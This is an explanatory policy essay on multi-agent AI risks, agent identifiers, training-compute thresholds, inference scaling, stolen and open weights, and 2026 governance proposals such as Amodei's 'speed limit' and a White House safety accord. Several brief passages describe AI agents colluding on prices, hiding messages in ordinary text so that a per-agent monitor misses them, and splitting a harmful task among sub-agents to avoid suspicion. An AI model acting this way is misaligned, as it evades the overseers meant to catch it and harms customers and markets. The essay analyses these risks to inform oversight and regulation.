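Agents that behave well alone can still cause harm together. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. The examples here are invented.

| Failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two agents repairing a program overwrite each other's changes |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Rival firms' agents flood a booking system to get the last delivery slot |
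| Collusion | Agents cooperate when they should compete | Shops' pricing agents raise their prices together |

Making each agent behave better would not solve all of these problems. In the booking example, each agent does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the owners' competing interests. Colluding agents might also hide messages in ordinary text, and a monitor that reads one agent at a time could easily miss them.

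Developers mostly test their systems in isolation. Hammond and colleagues want them to test groups as well, and to study how well the tests match real use. No one can test every combination, because n different agents form n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500, not counting larger groups. Their report is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it will, because groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare when it appeared in February 2025.

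Groups may also gain abilities that none of their members have. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "patchwork AGI" for the possibility that general ability could first appear in a group of weaker agents with complementary skills. A regulator that tests each model separately might then approve every model in a system it would have wanted to stop. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem show how much a group can achieve, but they are not a clear example of a patchwork because they used one very strong model.

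Tomašev and colleagues propose letting agents trade with one another in "sandbox economies", which have limited or no connection to the human economy. Market rules, auditable records, agents' reputations and human oversight would keep order. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests that higher-risk sectors may need to test agents in a fully sealed sandbox first, while low-risk sectors may not. For example, a bank could let its payment agents trade with play money for a month before connecting them to real accounts. A sandbox has no effect on agents whose owners never put them in it, and some faults will appear only when agents deal with real customers and criminals.

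### Tracing an agent

After an accident, investigators need to know which agent acted and who was responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A bank that received a suspicious payment order could then find out whom to contact.

A model's name does not identify a particular agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that agents from the same release also share a hash of their weights, a short code calculated from all the parameters. If 1,000 agents share a hash, the hash only narrows the search to those 1,000. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance, such as a single chat session. It argues that this is most justified when a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making financial transactions or contacting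 people.

If bad instructions from one user caused the harm, the provider can use the instance's identifier to stop that agent and leave the other 999 running. If the fault is in the weights, investigators can use the shared hash to find the other agents that need attention.

An agent can also split a harmful task among sub-agents, so that no single agent's actions look suspicious. Identifiers help here only if the record shows which agent created each sub-agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

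Someone who runs downloaded weights can omit the identifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that services that deal only with agents could refuse agents without an identifier. This is harder for a website that also serves people, because an agent without an identifier may pass for a human visitor. Identifiers will therefore work best at places such as banks and cloud providers, which can require them.

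### Training thresholds

Many rules use training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law uses 10²⁶ FLOP, together with revenue, to identify the companies it covers.

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that inference scaling could undermine this approach. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference. His own rule of thumb for trading inference against training gives about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still 60 times the EU threshold.

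If an ordinary answer costs $0.01, an answer with 10,000 times the inference costs $100. A company with a million customer questions would not pay $100 million to answer them. But someone with 20 important tasks, such as finding a way into 20 computer networks, would need only $2,000. The main limit, according to Ord, is that performance usually stops rising at some point, however much inference the user buys. Ruiloba Portilla found such plateaus, so a tenfold gap in training is easier to close with inference than a 1,000-fold gap.

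Ord revised the essay as a GovAI report in October 2025, so the report is not independent support. He now argues only that inference scaling complicates thresholds. The most capable models will probably still use a lot of training computation, and they benefit from extra inference too.

Small models are more likely to fall below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, or 4% of the threshold. A model with 32 billion active parameters, as many as Kimi K2.6 has, would need to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach it. If the regulator counts only a model's own training run, a small model distilled from a teacher far above the threshold could still fall below it.

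Even leading models can fall below a high training-compute threshold. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rule that applied that threshold to each model separately would not cover them. The EU's lower threshold might still cover them.

According to Ord, the EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk under Article 51 because of what it can do. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act requires developers to account for inference computation. Ord also considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained further to use large amounts of inference. This would cover more models but make the rule less clear. Counting the inference itself toward the threshold would be harder still, because the same model would be above it for one user and below it for another.

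A training threshold therefore works as a first filter for a few costly systems. Testing what a model can do with a large inference budget is a better guide for cheap systems, but regulators would have to test many more models.

### Stolen and open weights

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Ord's February essay estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about fourfold a year. Two years after a model was trained for $100 million, training an equivalent would cost about $6 million, so stealing it would save the thief that much. If running the model for millions of customers costs $1 billion a year, the saving is less than 1% of the first year's bill.

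High running costs prevent mass use much better than they prevent a single serious misuse. Ord concludes that scaling up inference would make stolen weights less valuable, but the GovAI report makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done. If a model costs $3,000 an hour to run, a 20-hour cyberattack costs $60,000, which many criminal groups and any government could afford.

Models that are cheap to run weaken the conclusion further. A thief with $1 million gets about 330 hours of work at $3,000 an hour, but nearly 280,000 hours at the $3.60 an hour implied by Redwood Research's figures. At the lower price, the weights are worth stealing until an equally good model is free to download. In 2026, such a model took somewhere between four and ten months to appear, so security matters most in the first months after a model is trained.

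Ord similarly argues that open-weight models offer users less and spread dangerous abilities less if they need a great deal of inference. Evidence from 2026 does not fit this well for ordinary frontier ability, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 soon matched GPT-5.4 at a lower cost. The argument may still hold for the hardest problems, where the best results need far more inference.

*The Politics of Inference Scaling* warns that while the best abilities are expensive to run, opponents of regulation can argue that open models need no rules against misuse, and that this exemption could remain after costs fall. It also warns of the opposite mistake, in which governments closely monitor the few large computing centres and continue after the reason for doing so has gone.

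### Computation spread over many sites

The two sources disagree about whether costly inference makes AI easier to monitor. *The Politics of Inference Scaling* predicts that there will be fewer places to control, because only big computing clusters could produce the best results. Ord expects more, because a company can spread inference over many data centres, whereas training benefits from having the chips together. He thinks monitoring data centres, checking cloud customers' identities and restricting chip exports would become less effective.

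The capacity figures support Ord's position. The agents in the Navier–Stokes run together produced about 410,000 tokens per second. A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro would need three or four GB300 racks to match that rate. Even if OpenAI's model needed 20 times as many chips, the run would fit on about 70 racks using less than 10 megawatts. Inspectors who looked only at the largest data centres could easily miss it.

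A training run at the EU threshold isn't especially visible either, since it takes only about 2,900 H100s for 100 days. But for now only a few companies have the weights of the best models, so a government can watch how those companies use their chips, wherever the chips are. Once similar weights are free to download, a government can't rely on watching those companies or the largest sites.

### The proposals of late 2026

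*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can be used to help build later frontier models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

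These proposals mostly fit the case of a few costly systems, because they depend on having few developers to inspect. They also cover use inside a company, which the EU's market rule leaves out. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting risk assessments before internal use and government power to block that use. Testing helps with cheap systems too, since one test of the weights covers every copy, but it has to include groups of agents to find the faults that arise when they interact.

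The waiting period matters more if the most capable AI is cheap to run. Suppose an AI starts at ten times an expert's cost. At Roodman and Bye's rate of decline, 13-fold a year, it would still cost five to seven times as much as the expert after 60 to 90 days, so its price would limit its use for longer than the rule would. If the AI is cheap from the first day, its developer could immediately set thousands of copies to work on the next model, and only the rule would stop it. The rule is harder to enforce after release because a provider may not be able to tell which customers are using the model for AI research.

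Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It may lengthen the period, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's three internal models appeared about 45 days apart on average. At that pace, a 14-day wait would leave researchers about 31 days with each new model before the next one arrived. If each new model counted as significantly more capable, a wait of 60 days or more would mean that researchers always worked with an older one.

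Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the wait but thinks it is too short. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only two or three days. These are medians of very wide ranges, and the 60-to-90-day figures assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland would rather limit the computation that companies use for AI research, and thinks that making AI safe will take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

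The White House's accord with six companies also fits a world of few developers. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies agreed in December:

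| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee's review |

The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, had already objected to the industry regulating itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An audit can partly address that objection if the auditor can publish its findings. The accord also does not cover companies that did not sign, such as DeepSeek, whose open weights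 anyone can run.

Liability could reach further, because it applies to whoever causes the harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. When many cheap agents are involved, a court may struggle to tell who failed to take reasonable care. If one company's buying agent and another's selling agent together ruin a supplier, each may have passed its own tests. The court would need a record of which agent did what and for whom, but neither Amodei's five principles nor the accord's four layers of control include agent identifiers.
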